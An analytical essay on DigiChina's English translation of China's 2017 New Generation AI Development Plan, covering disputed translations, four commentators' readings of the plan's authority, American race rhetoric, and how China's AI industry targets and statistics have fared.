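# DigiChina's translation of and commentary on China's 2017 New Generation AI Development Plan

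## The plan, the translation and disputed wording

The New Generation Artificial Intelligence Development Plan sets out the Chinese State Council's aims for artificial intelligence (AI) up to 2030. The State Council, the cabinet that stands above the ministries and provincial governments, completed the plan on 8 July 2017 and released it on 20 July. On 1 August, four specialists in Chinese technology policy published a full English translation and a three-part commentary through DigiChina, a new project at the Washington think tank New America. Anyone who can't read Chinese depends on the translators' choice of words, and readers were disputing some of those choices before the end of August.

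### The plan in outline

The plan has six parts. Part I surveys the situation. The State Council calls AI a new focus of international competition and a new engine of growth, and admits that China lacks major original results in basic theory, core algorithms and high-end chips. Part II sets out guiding principles and a three-step schedule, with targets for the size of the industry in 2020, 2025 and 2030. Part III, by far the longest, lists tasks ranging from basic research through smart farms, hospitals, courts and policing to military-civilian cooperation, supercomputers and a new state research programme. Part IV deals with money and other resources, which the government is to steer and the market is to allocate. It also encourages Chinese AI companies to buy and invest abroad. Part V covers laws, ethical norms, tax breaks, technical standards, supervision, retraining for workers and AI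 lessons in schools. Part VI, on administration, gives the Ministry of Science and Technology an office to push the plan forward and provides for annual and mid-term reviews.

The plan's main goal, the last in its schedule, is for Chinese AI to reach "world-leading levels, making China the world's primary AI innovation center" by 2030 (DigiChina, *Full Translation*, 2017).

### The translators and the history of the text

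Four people translated the plan. Rogier Creemers worked at the Leiden Asia Centre in the Netherlands, Graham Webster at Yale Law School's Paul Tsai China Center, and Paul Triolo at Eurasia Group, a political-risk consultancy. The translation listed no affiliation for the fourth, Elsa Kania. By November she was an adjunct fellow at the Center for a New American Security (CNAS), the Washington think tank that published her *Battlefield Singularity* (2017), on China's military uses of AI. John Costello, a fellow at New America, commented on the draft translation. The translators took responsibility for any errors and gave an e-mail address for corrections.

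DigiChina was hardly an institution when it translated the plan, which it counts among its first major translations. In the Stanford Cyber Policy Center's *Q&A with Graham Webster of the Program on Geopolitics, Technology, and Governance*, Webster recalled that people at several think tanks, consultancies and universities began working together informally before approaching New America. In June 2019 New America (2019) announced that Stanford University would join it in running the project, and by October 2021 New America was directing readers to Stanford for all DigiChina material, including older texts.

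The translation has barely changed since it was published. It first came out as a PDF with "Next Generation" in the title. In October 2018 Webster changed this to "New Generation" to match DigiChina's other writing, and noted that the rest of the translation was unchanged. The US Air Force reprinted it in 2021 in the China Aerospace Studies Institute's *In Their Own Words*. The reprint uses "New Generation" in the heading but still has "Next Generation" in the introduction, which was copied from New America.

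"New generation" is a better translation than "next generation". The title of the State Council's *新一代人工智能发展规划* (2017) uses 新一代, literally "new generation", while its drafters used a different expression, 下一代 ("next generation"), for social networks and supercomputers still to come. In Xinhua's *AI development plan shows China's vision* (2017), Wang Zhigang, then vice minister of science and technology, described the new generation of AI as the product of the internet, big data, supercomputers and neuroscience, with deep learning among its features. That generation was already under way in 2017, but "next" suggests it had yet to arrive.

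Translating 新一代 ("new generation") as "next generation" was an easy mistake to make. The Beijing office of NEDO, a Japanese government agency for industrial technology, made the same choice in NEDO's provisional translation, *次世代人工知能発展計画* (2017), and told users to consult the Chinese. But Kania had already written "New Generation" on 28 July, in *The Dual-Use Dilemma in China's New AI Plan* (2017). The 2018 correction changed only the title, and a heading in Part III still has "next-generation" for 新一代. The difference matters little, since the lists of research topics show what sort of technology the State Council had in mind.

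### Safety and security

The Chinese word 安全 (*anquan*) covers both "safety" and "security". In English, security is mostly protection against people who mean harm, such as spies and hackers, while safety also includes protection against accidents and faulty machines. *Anquan* occurs eight times in the subsection of Part V on the supervision of AI, and DigiChina translated it as "security", "secure" or "cybersecurity" every time.

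Wei Dai, a cryptographer who also writes about AI risk, objected to this in August 2017 in a comment on the forum LessWrong, under fortyeridania's *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), a post linking to the commentary. Wei Dai called it the main error in the passage and retranslated the whole subsection, choosing the English word by context. Another translation of the full plan, the Foundation for Law and International Affairs' *A New Generation of Artificial Intelligence Development Plan* (2017), by Flora Sapio, Weiming Chen and Adrian Lo, gives a third reading. All three versions use "security" for national security and for the two mentions of computer networks, but they differ on the other five instances.

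| Chinese | DigiChina | Wei Dai | Foundation for Law and International Affairs |
|---|---|---|---|
| 安全监管 (in the heading) | security supervision | safety supervision | safety supervision |
| 安全防护体系 | security protection system | safety and security protection system | safety protection system |
| 安全监测预警 | security monitoring | safety monitoring | safety monitoring |
| 安全可控 | secure and controllable | safe and controllable | safe |
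| 安全认证 | security certification | safety certification | safety certification |

The subsection opens with national security and the protection of secrets, then turns to jobs, social ethics, the abuse of personal data, and tests of how complex, uncertain and interpretable AI products are. For most of these later topics, an English speaker would say "safety". Because the translation uses "security" throughout, the whole subsection looks like a programme for guarding the state and its networks. The DigiChina translators chose "safety" elsewhere. Three subsections earlier, they translated the same four characters, 安全监管, as "safety supervision", and in Part I the development of AI is to be "safe, reliable, and controllable". Triolo and Webster, in their part of the commentary, wrote of "mechanisms for safety and supervision".

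So Wei Dai was right about the word, and the difference matters because someone searching the English text for a Chinese policy on AI safety could miss the main passage on it. The term "AI safety" could also mislead readers on LessWrong, where it usually means keeping very capable systems under human control. The passage does not go that far. The near-term concern it lists is employment, and the long-term one is social ethics.

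The retranslation also corrected an error that Wei Dai did not single out. The State Council wanted a two-tiered regulatory structure, but readers cannot tell what the tiers are from DigiChina's wording ("design accountability, and application of the supervision of a two-tiered regulatory structure"). In the Chinese, one tier is accountability for how developers design a system and the other is supervision of how people apply it, with equal weight on both. Wei Dai's wording ("design accountability and application monitoring") is nearly right, omitting only the equal weight. For anyone interested in how China meant to regulate AI, this error matters more than the choice between "safety" and "security", because this is the only place in the subsection where the State Council describes the structure of the system it wanted.

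DigiChina has not changed the disputed wording. Webster's October 2018 note rules out any change beyond the title, and Wei Dai's corrections appeared on a forum that the translators may never have seen.

### "Primary", "premier" or "a major"

English versions of the 2030 aim have differed from the start. The translation and the introduction to the commentary, Creemers, Triolo and colleagues' *China's Plan to 'Lead' in AI* (2017), both use "primary". Kania, in the same commentary, writes "premier innovation center". The Chinese business outlet Caixin reported "a major center" in Caixin Global's *China Outlines Ambitions to Become World Leader in AI by 2025*, though the headline was much bolder than the article. The Foundation for Law and International Affairs used "the major" centre, a slightly unidiomatic wording that shows how difficult the phrase is to translate. The government's own English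 summary, *China issues guideline on artificial intelligence development* (2017), has only "a global innovation center".

The Chinese phrase is 世界主要人工智能创新中心. The adjective 主要 (*zhuyao*) can mean "main" or "major", and Chinese has no articles, so the grammar does not show whether the State Council meant the one main centre or one of a few.

Elsewhere, the plan uses 主要 to mean both "main" and "major". In the 2025 goals, AI is to become the 主要 force behind industrial upgrading, which DigiChina naturally translates as "the main driving force". In Part I, the State Council writes of 世界主要发达国家, which DigiChina translates as "the world's major developed countries". That phrase has the same structure as the one about the innovation centre, with "world" and then 主要 before a noun, and it plainly refers to several countries. The end of the 2030 sentence also supports "major", since it has China joining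 the front rank of innovative countries, a place it would share. "A major centre" is therefore the safer reading. "The primary centre" is possible, but choosing it settles a question that the drafters left open. "Premier" goes further by adding a claim of being the best, which 主要 does not imply.

The strong wording spread. By December 2017, CNAS's *China Is On a Whole-of-Nation Push for AI* (2017) said that Chinese leaders were aiming for the "premier AI innovation center" and that the United States was in danger of being eclipsed. The European Chamber's *China's AI Ambitions* described the target as China becoming "the dominant global player" by 2030. It is hard to find any basis for that phrase in the Chinese text.

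The disputed wording matters little as a measure of ambition, because the same 2030 goals include world-leading theory, technology and applications, a world-leading industry and the "commanding heights" of AI science. Both English versions of these goals are slightly too strong, because they omit 总体 ("on the whole"), which comes before "world-leading" in the Chinese. The disputed phrase is weak evidence that China had announced a race with a single winner, since an argument based on "primary" or "premier" depends on a translator's choice.

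### "Robot alienation"

In the subsection on laws and ethics, the State Council promises that China will take part in the global governance of AI and study major problems common to all countries. The translation gives two examples, "robot alienation and safety supervision". On LessWrong, the machine-learning researcher David Krueger asked what "robot alienation" meant and got no firm answer.

The Chinese phrase is 机器人异化. Wei Dai explained that in 异化, the first character means roughly "different" or "abnormal" and the second means "transform". In China the pair usually refers to Marx's theory of alienation, which would explain the translation. A web search for the whole phrase found little besides the plan. Wei Dai guessed that the drafters meant robots developing alien values, at odds with human ones. Krueger passed on a friend's suggestion that the phrase referred to people who lose their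 jobs to robots.

The second guess fits the plan badly, because the State Council writes openly about lost jobs elsewhere. The subsection on training refers to people whom AI has put out of work, so the plan had no need for an obscure phrase. Something like Wei Dai's reading, in which a robot changes into something abnormal, fits better because the neighbouring words are about safety supervision. But the drafters never define the term, and a Marxist sense, in which people's own creations come to dominate them, would fit equally well. The rival translation also has "robot alienation", but this is weaker confirmation than it seems, because the two English versions share some very odd phrases. One is "Adhere to focus on doing things", which translates a stock Chinese slogan about concentrating resources on big undertakings. The shared phrases suggest a common source, perhaps machine translation,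 though neither team mentions one.

The phrase's uncertain meaning doesn't matter to the plan as a programme, because the phrase is one item in a list of research topics, with no budget or date attached. It matters to the narrower question of whether the Chinese government in 2017 recognised a danger of AI systems slipping out of human control, but two ambiguous characters are weak evidence that it did.

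### Other slips in the translation

DigiChina's translation makes a plainer mistake four sentences before "robot alienation", in a passage Wei Dai quoted without comment. In the translation, the government is to clarify "the main body of AI" and related rights and duties. The Chinese term is 法律主体, "legal subject", meaning whoever or whatever can hold rights and bear duties in law. The State Council was asking for a decision on who is legally responsible when an AI system is involved, conceivably including the system itself, but the English wording doesn't convey this.

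The translation loses some of the plan's references to ethics and risk. In Part I, the Chinese lists a possible shock to "law and social ethics" among the risks of AI, but the translators wrote "legal and social theories", apparently reading 伦理 (ethics) as 理论 (theory). In Part VI, they have "theoretical" challenges where the Foundation for Law and International Affairs has "ethical" ones. They also omit a clause in Part II's guiding principles about meeting risks and challenges with foresight. The translation still contains plenty about ethics and risk, so a careful reader would understand that the plan addresses them, but with somewhat less emphasis than in the Chinese.

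Other errors would mislead specialists. The plan calls for leading companies to set up market-based AI development *funds* (基金), but DigiChina translates the word as "bases", so an investor would miss one of the plan's few specific ideas about private money. In the box of research topics, "deep intensive learning" should be "deep reinforcement learning", the family of methods behind the Go program AlphaGo.

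DigiChina translates one item in the same box, 通用人工智能数学模型与理论, as "common AI data models and theories". "Data" should be "mathematical", and 通用人工智能 is now the usual Chinese term for artificial general intelligence, AI with abilities as broad as a person's. The phrase can also mean general-purpose mathematical models for AI, and it is one topic among dozens, so it is not enough to conclude that the State Council had made general intelligence a national goal in 2017. But English readers could not see this ambiguity from the translation "common AI".

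## What authority the commentators thought the plan had

The 2017 plan had strong political backing, little legal force and no budget of its own. In their commentary, the four translators disagreed about how much authority this gave it. Within months, prominent Americans were citing the plan with far fewer reservations than any of the four had expressed.

### Law, rank and money

The State Council issued the plan with a notice, its document No. 35 of 2017. In it, the council told provincial governments, its own ministries and the bodies directly under it to "please carefully implement" the plan, in the Foundation for Law and International Affairs translation. This was an instruction from a superior to subordinates. The plan is neither a statute, which would come from the National People's Congress or its standing committee, nor one of the binding regulations that the State Council can make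 itself. A company could not break it, and in Part V the State Council treats laws on AI as still to be written. *The Chinese Approach to Artificial Intelligence* (2021) is therefore too loose in calling the plan a "legislative effort".

The notice did carry weight inside the government. In April 2018 the Ministry of Education wrote a plan for universities "specifically to implement" it, according to the translation in *AI Innovation Action Plan for Institutions of Higher Education* by CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University. A month later Jiangsu province's economic and information commission cited the notice, document No. 35, at the head of its own AI policy. In *China's Big AI Diffusion Plan is Here. Will it Work?*, Matt Sheehan, who studies Chinese AI policy at the Carnegie Endowment, compares plans like this to American executive orders. The Chinese plans are less specific than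 an act of Congress, which lays down who will do what, under what authority and with how much money, and are vaguer even than executive orders. But Sheehan thinks they can influence mayors, investors, university presidents and even parents deciding what their children should study.

The plan's political rank was high, though AI had only recently become a priority. In The Diplomat's *China's AI Agenda Advances* (2018), Kania noted that AI was not among the 15 scientific "megaprojects" that the government launched in August 2016. The Ministry of Science and Technology (MOST) did not announce it as the sixteenth until May 2017. Two months later, MOST vice minister Wang Zhigang told Xinhua that the plan had put AI at the level of national strategy, which showed how much importance the Party leadership attached to it. In October 2018, Xi Jinping led a study session on AI for the Politburo, the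 Party's top decision-making body. The introduction to DigiChina's *Translation* (2018) of a report on the session quotes the scholar Yiyi Lu, who says leaders use such sessions partly to send signals to lower officials. CSET's *At the 20th Collective Study Session of the CCP Central Committee Politburo* (2025) notes that the Politburo did not hold another session on AI until April 2025.

The plan is weakest on funding. Part IV names government funds, angel investors, venture capital, the financial markets and public-private partnerships, but gives no sum for any of them. Gregory Allen, in CNAS's *Understanding China's AI Strategy* (2019), wrote that total government spending was undisclosed but "clearly in the tens of billions of dollars". His examples were two regional governments that had each committed 100 billion yuan, about $14.7 billion. Much of the money therefore depended on local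 governments being able and willing to pay. In MacroPolo's *How China's Massive AI Plan Actually Works* (2018), Sheehan contrasted the plan with high-speed rail. Central officials designed the rail network, state companies largely built it, and the central government spent around $360 billion on it in a decade. The AI plan also has an ambitious goal set in Beijing, but it does not rely on central officials, state companies and central funding in the same way.

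### A long list with few means

Creemers, who wrote the first part of the commentary, traced the plan to a style of reasoning left over from the planned economy. In Party theory, each period of history has a "dominant contradiction" (主要矛盾, more often translated as "principal contradiction"), the tension that matters most at the time. Officials derive smaller problems from it, and further problems from those, and the country must solve them all to reach the next period. Creemers compared this to a champagne pyramid, with the contradiction as the top glass. In his paraphrase, the contradiction in August 2017 was between the nation's high material needs and its lagging productivity. Chinese leaders had looked to science and technology to resolve it since Deng Xiaoping's time, and AI followed several rounds of what they called "informatization".

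Eleven weeks later, the Party changed the contradiction at the top of Creemers's pyramid. On 18 October 2017, Xi told the 19th Party Congress that it was now between "unbalanced and inadequate development" and the people's growing needs for a better life. The new version suits the plan at least as well as the old one, since much of Part III is about hospitals, care for the elderly, transport and pollution. But the State Council did not have to rewrite the plan after the change, which suggests that the plan was only loosely connected to the contradiction. The plan's section on guiding ideology also leaves the contradiction out, though it invokes other Party formulas, such as the "four comprehensives" and the "two centennial goals". Creemers's pyramid is a good account of how Chinese officials justify a plan, but it doesn't explain very well why they chose AI in 2017.

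Creemers wrote that the plan is "not a moonshot". The Moon landing had one clear goal, he argued, whereas the plan looks like a child's list for Santa, with "little insight" into how to achieve any of it except by spending money. He also thought the drafters had included some phrases only to "soothe ruffled feathers" in a bureaucracy that works by consensus. He expected the mixture of aims to cause trouble, as it had in China's informatization drive. That drive helped to spread internet access and coincided with some spectacular business successes, but it left serious security and compatibility problems.

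The text mostly supports Creemers on means. Parts IV to VI contain some, including tax breaks and an implementation office. But in Part VI the State Council leaves officials to break down the tasks, name the units responsible and draw up the schedules later, and the document would need those details to be a plan rather than a list. The claim about ruffled feathers is harder to check, since Creemers gave no examples. A plausible example is the passage in Part III that ties AI to existing state projects, including brain science, quantum computing and a deep-sea station, all of which presumably had sponsors to please.

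Creemers warned against dismissing the plan as "merely a paper-generating exercise", because officials had spent real political capital on it and would put considerable resources into carrying it out. He also warned against seeing it as a ploy for world domination. He thought China's leaders were mainly worried about problems at home, such as the cost of health care in an ageing country, and that military modernisation was one goal among several.

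Sheehan thought that Creemers had "nailed the description" by calling the plan Santa's list, but had underestimated the effect such a list could have. In English, the "Focus Tasks" take up 6,704 words and the strategic objectives 530. Sheehan argued that an ambitious mayor would look through the tasks for something to deliver, hoping to be promoted. Creemers also expected resources to follow, so their views were closer than they may seem. Sheehan added an explanation of why officials would act on the plan, based on how the Party evaluates them, although he conceded that the exact criteria are not public.

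### A ministry's bid for relevance

Triolo and Webster thought the plan served the interests of the science bureaucracy, including the Ministry of Science and Technology, which they described as "waning". They noted that the plan links AI to almost every other notable science programme and sets up an AI office inside the ministry. It also puts a "leading small group" for science and technology reform in charge. Xi uses several of these high-level committees to coordinate the bureaucracy, and the science group sometimes competed with the one for cybersecurity and informatization.

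This evidence is circumstantial but fairly good. Zeng (2020) recounts in *China's Artificial Intelligence Innovation* that MOST co-wrote a three-year AI plan in May 2016 with the economic planning agency, the industry ministry and the Party's cyberspace group. A little over a year later, it had sole charge of the implementation office. Zeng also describes central agencies fighting over who would decide AI policy. Still, a ministry's wish to stay relevant explains only why MOST would want such a plan, and the State Council must have had its own reasons for issuing it.

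Triolo and Webster doubted that officials or government scientists would lead China's AI development in any substantive way, because private companies held the crucial data and could pay for the best people. They thought these companies would probably make China one of the world leaders in several kinds of application by 2030, perhaps with little help from the state's plan. The drafters had already conceded much of this. One of the plan's four basic principles, "market-dominant," gives companies the main role in choosing technical routes and developing product standards.

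They also questioned what it would mean for one country to lead in AI. Many applications depend on data from a particular culture, language or place, so a Chinese company might be unmatched at processing Chinese and still be unable to sell the same service in another language. The language example is now out of date, because large language models work in many languages. In March 2026 the Chinese government said in its annual work report that Chinese models had "spearheaded" the global open-source AI ecosystem, as Martin Chorzempa of the Peterson Institute noted in DigiChina's *Forum* (2026). But the broader objection still holds, because a country can be ahead in applications and behind in chips, and the plan gives no way to combine the two into an overall measure of leadership.

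Triolo and Webster called the plan's recognition of the need for laws and ethical principles "uncommonly foresighted", even though their translation understated some of the passages on ethics. They said Chinese rules would reflect China's system of government, so the United States and the European Union should develop rules that reflected their own values.

The commentators' most speculative suggestion was that AI could shift power inside China. If it worked as well in government as the plan envisaged, it could become a new power base within the party-state, as the security apparatus had been under its former chief, Zhou Yongkang, who was in prison by 2017. AI could also give technology companies more influence. That soon became harder, because the government began a crackdown on big technology companies in 2020 that, by Sheehan's dating, lasted until 2022 or 2023.

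### Detail, funding and military use

Kania came closer to taking the plan's ambitions at face value. She started from the Chinese leadership's belief that technological innovation, especially in AI, is central to international competition. She argued that the plan was more than aspirational rhetoric because it contained a detailed agenda "with sustained focus and significant funding", so China might come to lead the world in AI, "potentially surpassing the United States in the process". She had used almost the same words in *China's Artificial Intelligence Revolution* (2017), an article she wrote for The Diplomat soon after the plan's release. In that article she also cautioned that the plan's implementation remained to be seen.

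The funding is the weak premise in Kania's argument, because the plan commits no particular amount. In the earlier article she wrote that the government would "establish a national development fund for AI", but Part IV of the plan leaves the AI development funds to companies and industry alliances to set up. Local governments later promised very large sums, so her expectation was sounder than her evidence. The plan's detail is also ambiguous evidence, since Kania took the long agenda as a sign of seriousness and Creemers took it as a failure to set priorities.

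She also described obstacles to the plan. She repeated its admissions of weakness in chips and original research, and took Chinese companies' aggressive recruitment abroad as a sign of a talent shortage at home. She expected the plan's encouragement of foreign acquisitions to cause friction, when the United States was already debating tighter reviews of Chinese investment.

Kania was the only one of the four commentators to discuss military use at length. The plan calls for military-civil fusion, a national strategy under which civilian and military institutions share research and resources. AI is to support command decisions, defence equipment and what the translation calls "military deduction" (军事推演, better translated as "war-gaming"). Kania expected the Chinese armed forces to use these advances for "intelligentized" warfare, but warned that adapting a breakthrough from one domain to another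 might not be straightforward. She also discussed domestic surveillance, noting that the authorities were already using facial recognition to track down criminals and dissidents.

Military-civil fusion is one of the six groups of tasks in Part III, and the plan's goals for 2025 and 2030 also mention national defence. Creemers was right that it is one aim among many, but an analyst of China's armed forces had good reason to single it out.

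Kania gave companies more of the credit in her later articles. In a December 2017 CNAS commentary, she still described a "whole-of-nation" strategy involving 15 central agencies, although she also named Baidu, Alibaba, Tencent and iFlytek as the companies that had been leading China's AI revolution. In February 2018 she wrote in The Diplomat that private enterprises' efforts had "predated more recent policy support". In *China's embrace of AI*, published by the European Council on Foreign Relations, she called it "a common misconception among Westerners" that China's approach was primarily state-driven. She now described it as market-oriented with strong state support, which is close to what Triolo and Webster had argued from the beginning.

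### Where the three views conflict

DigiChina summed up the commentary in October 2019, in the introduction to its first special report, *AI Policy and China*. It said the four translators had split up to give three views of the plan: as a legacy of central planning, as "a bureaucratic maneuver by its authors" with a foresighted approach to governance, and as a detailed plan that could portend "surpassing the United States". The summary is fair, but so short that it makes the three views sound further apart than they were. It leaves out Creemers's insistence that real resources would follow and Kania's account of China's weaknesses.

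Much of the difference is in emphasis. A ministry can promote a plan for its own purposes and fill it with other people's wishes while the country's leaders still take its goals seriously. Creemers stressed domestic problems and Kania foreign competition, and Part I contains support for both views.

The commentators disagree about how much a government plan could change the outcome. Kania treated the plan and its funding as a reason to expect Chinese leadership in AI. Triolo and Webster thought that companies might well get China there anyway, at least in some applications. Triolo went further in a 2019 conference paper. *China's AI trajectory is set by entrepreneurs and international collaboration*, a summary of that paper by Triolo and Scott, argues that many Western analyses wrongly attribute China's AI growth to the plan. Sheehan, who talked to Chinese entrepreneurs, investors and students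 at the time, believes that the plan had "a real material impact", but he admits that nobody can fully separate its effect from the existing momentum. This is a serious problem for both sides, because AI was booming in many countries after 2017 and we can't observe how China would have developed without the plan.

DigiChina's introduction also said that the plan's drafters might acknowledge that their targets were "educated guesses". People in Washington had spent two years treating those targets as a timetable.

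### The plan as evidence of a race

Eric Schmidt, then chairman of Google's parent company Alphabet and head of a Pentagon advisory board, did the most to popularise the timetable. In November 2017 he told a Washington conference that he had read China's strategy and that it was "pretty simple". The transcript, CNAS's *Eric Schmidt Keynote Address at the Center for a New American Security* (2017), shows that his version differed greatly from the plan.

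| Date | The plan (DigiChina's translation) | Schmidt's version |
|---|---|---|
| 2020 | "in step with globally advanced levels" | China will have "caught up" |
| 2025 | "some technologies and applications" at a world-leading level | China will be "better than us" |
| 2030 | "world-leading levels" in theories, technologies and applications | China will "dominate the industries of AI" |

The 2020 line is reasonable, but the other two are not. Schmidt turned leadership in some areas into general superiority and a world-leading level into domination, then told the audience that the Chinese government had "said that". His own forecast was much milder. Asked about the next five years, he assumed that the American lead would continue and that China would catch up quickly, possibly reaching the same level by the end, but he found it hard to see how China could have passed the United States by then.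 He used the alarming timetable to argue for more federal money for basic research and easier immigration for scientists, and he compared the moment to Sputnik.

Others dropped the qualifications Schmidt did make. According to Defense One's *China Will Surpass US in AI Around 2025, Says Google's Eric Schmidt* (2017), he disliked the term "arms race", partly because he thought it limiting to define AI as a weapon. Yet the Washington Examiner's report of the talk, *Google: China's military plans to 'dominate' artificial intelligence*, attributed the plan to the armed forces, although the civilian cabinet had issued it. A month later, the Council on Foreign Relations' *China's Artificial Intelligence Strategy Poses a Credible Threat to U.S. Tech Leadership* (2017) reported that China had announced it would lead the world in AI by 2025, five years before the date in the plan.

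Transformer's *How Silicon Valley sold Washington an AI race*, published in 2026, dates American fears of losing an AI race to the plan's release and describes how companies used those fears. In 2018, for instance, Mark Zuckerberg warned the Senate that restricting American work on facial recognition would mean falling behind Chinese competitors. The article quotes Sheehan and Webster disputing the idea that China is racing towards artificial general intelligence. Webster finds little in most Chinese discussion that resembles the American story of one laboratory carrying humanity into a new era. This is a good argument about general intelligence, but it is less decisive about the 2017 plan, which hardly mentions the subject but does call AI "a new focus of international competition".

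Zeng counts Kania's 2017 work among readings of the plan as a national masterplan, and criticises these readings for assuming that Beijing can direct everyone towards one goal. Zeng argues that the plan is closer to a loose slogan, which local governments and companies used to pursue money and growth. Fourteen provinces issued 20 AI plans in 2015 and 2016, before the State Council issued its own. This is strong evidence against a chain of command, but we can infer little about the central leadership's aims from the motives of provincial officials. Zeng accepts that geopolitical thinking shaped the strategy at the top.

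There is still a good case for taking the stated ambition seriously. The Future of Humanity Institute's *Deciphering China's AI Dream*, by Jeffrey Ding, finds in the plan a clear ambition to lead the world, and evidence that China used American AI strategy in particular as a reference point. Allen, who made four trips to China in the second half of 2018 to meet officials and executives, concluded that Xi and other leaders believed that being at the forefront of AI was critical to future military and economic power. In October 2018, Xi told the Politburo that China must be in the "front ranks" of AI theory and hold the core technologies in its own hands. Talk of a race also came from China, where a Tsinghua University report that Allen cites described the country as being in a race of "two giants" with the United States. Allen also met Chinese officials who were worried about an AI arms race.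 He wrote that China's development and export of increasingly autonomous weapons ran counter to its stated aim of avoiding one, though this did not necessarily make the officials insincere.

AI has become a higher priority since then. In DigiChina's forum, Chorzempa counted 52 mentions of it in the five-year plan that China adopted in March 2026, compared with six in the plan adopted in 2021. Triolo wrote in the same forum that AI had become "the organizing logic for a broad industrial transformation". He also wrote that China's five-year plans had long since become "high-level guidance", with some flexibility in how to achieve their priorities.

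## The targets for 2020, 2025 and 2030, and what became of them

For each of the plan's three dates, the State Council set a technical goal, two targets for the size of the industry and a stage of lawmaking to reach. According to the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology (MIIT), China passed the 2030 target for the core AI industry five years early, but officials seem to have broadened what they count as "core" as the industry grew.

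The table summarizes the targets in DigiChina's translation. "Core industry" means businesses that make AI products and services, and "related industries" means business that AI stimulates in other sectors.

| | 2020 | 2025 | 2030 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Technical level | In step with globally advanced levels | Major breakthroughs in basic theory; some technologies and applications world-leading | Theories, technologies and applications world-leading |
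| Core AI industry | Over 150 billion yuan | Over 400 billion yuan | Over 1 trillion yuan |
| Related industries | Over 1 trillion yuan | Over 5 trillion yuan | Over 10 trillion yuan |
| Laws and ethics | First ethical norms, policies and regulations, in some areas | First system of laws, regulations, ethical norms and policies; ability to assess and control AI security | More comprehensive laws, regulations, norms and policies |

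### How ambitious the numbers were

To meet the targets, the core industry would have to grow by about 22% a year from 2020 to 2025 and by 20% a year from 2025 to 2030. Related industries would have to grow by 38% a year in the first period but only 15% in the second. These rates are fast but not extreme for a young industry.

The first target looks much more ambitious. The State Council gave no figure for the industry's size in 2017, as Caixin Global pointed out that July, and the consultancy iiMedia Research put it at 15.2 billion yuan. Reaching 150 billion in three years would require growth of about 115% a year.

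The drafters may have started from a bigger number. Jeffrey Ding did the same calculation for the Future of Humanity Institute in 2018, but warned that the State Council might be using another estimate. He also noted that the three-year AI plan of May 2016 had aimed for an AI market in the "hundreds of billions" of yuan by 2018. An official who believed in that goal would have found 150 billion by 2020 modest. Outside forecasts also varied widely. Those that the McKinsey Global Institute reported for the world AI market in 2025 ranged from $644 million to $126 billion. In 2019, DigiChina remarked that the drafters might call their targets "educated guesses", which seems fair, though it perhaps overstates how much the drafters had to go on.

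### The 2020 target

In September 2020 Wang Zhijun, a vice minister at MIIT, said that the core AI industry had reached 51 billion yuan by the end of 2019, according to Xinhua's *Scale of China's core AI industry hit 51b yuan in 2019* (2020). iiMedia Research's *2020年中国新基建时代人工智能产业发展报告* (2020) gives the same number, so the ministry and the consultancy probably used the same estimate. The industry would have had to almost triple in a year to reach the 2020 target.

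An official figure for the core industry in 2020 is hard to find. The nearest is from the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology (CAICT), a research institute under MIIT, which put the "AI industry", without the word "core", at 303.1 billion yuan. Xinhua reported this as growth of 15.1%, which implies about 263 billion in 2019, roughly five times the 51 billion the vice minister had given for that year. By CAICT's count, China had passed the 2020 target before the year began. If the ministry's figure also grew by 15.1%, it reached only about 59 billion in 2020, so China probably missed the target by a long way on that count.

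Later official figures for the core industry are too large to belong to the same series as the 51 billion yuan figure. By January 2024 MIIT put the industry at 500 billion yuan, already above the 2025 target, according to CCTV's *我国人工智能企业数量超4400家 算力总规模全球第二* (2024). *Scale of China's AI industry over 578b yuan in 2023* (Yan, 2024) covers another report, which put the core industry at 578.4 billion yuan in 2023, up 13.9% from about 508 billion in 2022. If all these figures belonged to one series, the industry would have grown tenfold between 2019 and 2022, then only 14% in 2023.

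It is much more likely that officials had moved to a wider definition. This is an inference, but the numbers support it fairly strongly. CAICT's figure of 303 billion yuan for 2020 is consistent with the later figures, with growth of about 29% a year to 2022. CAICT has also adopted the plan's term "core industry". Its *人工智能产业发展研究报告（2025年）* (2026) says the "core industry" passed 900 billion yuan in 2024, and Xinhua's *China's AI industry thrives with over 5,300 enterprises* (2025) gives the same figure simply as the size of the AI industry.

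Even the recent figures differ. CAICT's growth rate for 2024 implies about 730 billion yuan in 2023, a quarter more than the 578.4 billion that Yan reported. The China Internet Network Information Center put the 2024 figure at just over 700 billion, according to People's Posts and Telecommunications News' *China's AI Industry Surpasses 700 billion Yuan in 2024* (2025).

### What counts as core

CAICT divides the industry into three layers. TechNode's *China holds 15% of global AI firms* (2025) gives each layer's revenue in 2024, and Xinhua's *China's AI industry tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025, up 40 pct* (2026) gives each layer's growth in 2025. Applying that growth to the 2024 revenue produces a rough breakdown for 2025.

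| Layer | 2024 (billion yuan) | Growth in 2025 | 2025, calculated (billion yuan) |
|---|---|---|---|
| Infrastructure | 309.9 | 59% | 493 |
| Models and frameworks | 31.5 | 189% | 91 |
| Applications | 566.5 | 22% | 691 |
| Total | 907.9 | 40% | 1,275 |

The layers' combined growth matches the 40% that CAICT reported for the whole industry, so CAICT does not seem to have changed its definition between those two years. The total also fits the "more than 1.2 trillion yuan" that the industry minister, Li Lecheng, announced in Xinhua's *China's core AI industry scale tops 1.2 trln yuan in 2025* (2026).

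Applications make up more than half of the total, and TechNode attributes their growth in 2024 to AI-powered phones, computers and connected cars. It is debatable whether a car with AI in it belongs to the core industry. The 2016 plan that Ding described separated "core AI technologies", such as chips, basic software and computer vision, from smart vehicles, wearable devices and robots. Ding took this to mean that core companies make AI that any industry can use, while related companies apply it in a particular industry.

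Excluding the applications layer to match that narrow reading leaves about 584 billion yuan in 2025, comfortably above the 2025 target but well short of the 1 trillion yuan target for 2030. This estimate is rough because some applications are general-purpose. The 2017 plan doesn't clearly support the narrow reading, since the State Council also wanted to build world-leading companies in self-driving cars, robots and wearable devices.

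The official categories for AI have changed over the years. Zhu, Geng and He (2026), one of whom works at the research institute of China's National Bureau of Statistics, describe some of the changes in *Reflections and Practices on Statistical Monitoring of the Artificial Intelligence Industry*. In 2018 a white paper from a standards institute divided AI into core, associated and derivative businesses, much as the plan had. The 2021 edition used foundation, technology and application layers instead, and by 2024 an MIIT guide had four layers.

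Zhu and colleagues propose their own classification, in which the core industry includes chip manufacturing and "digital content services" such as e-books, online music, films and games. A company in another line of business can qualify if its description of its main activity contains one of 110 keywords, including "blockchain" and "database", and the relevant departments agree. They tested the classification on one unnamed region and found that core AI revenue grew by 11.6% in 2024 and profits fell by 2.1%.

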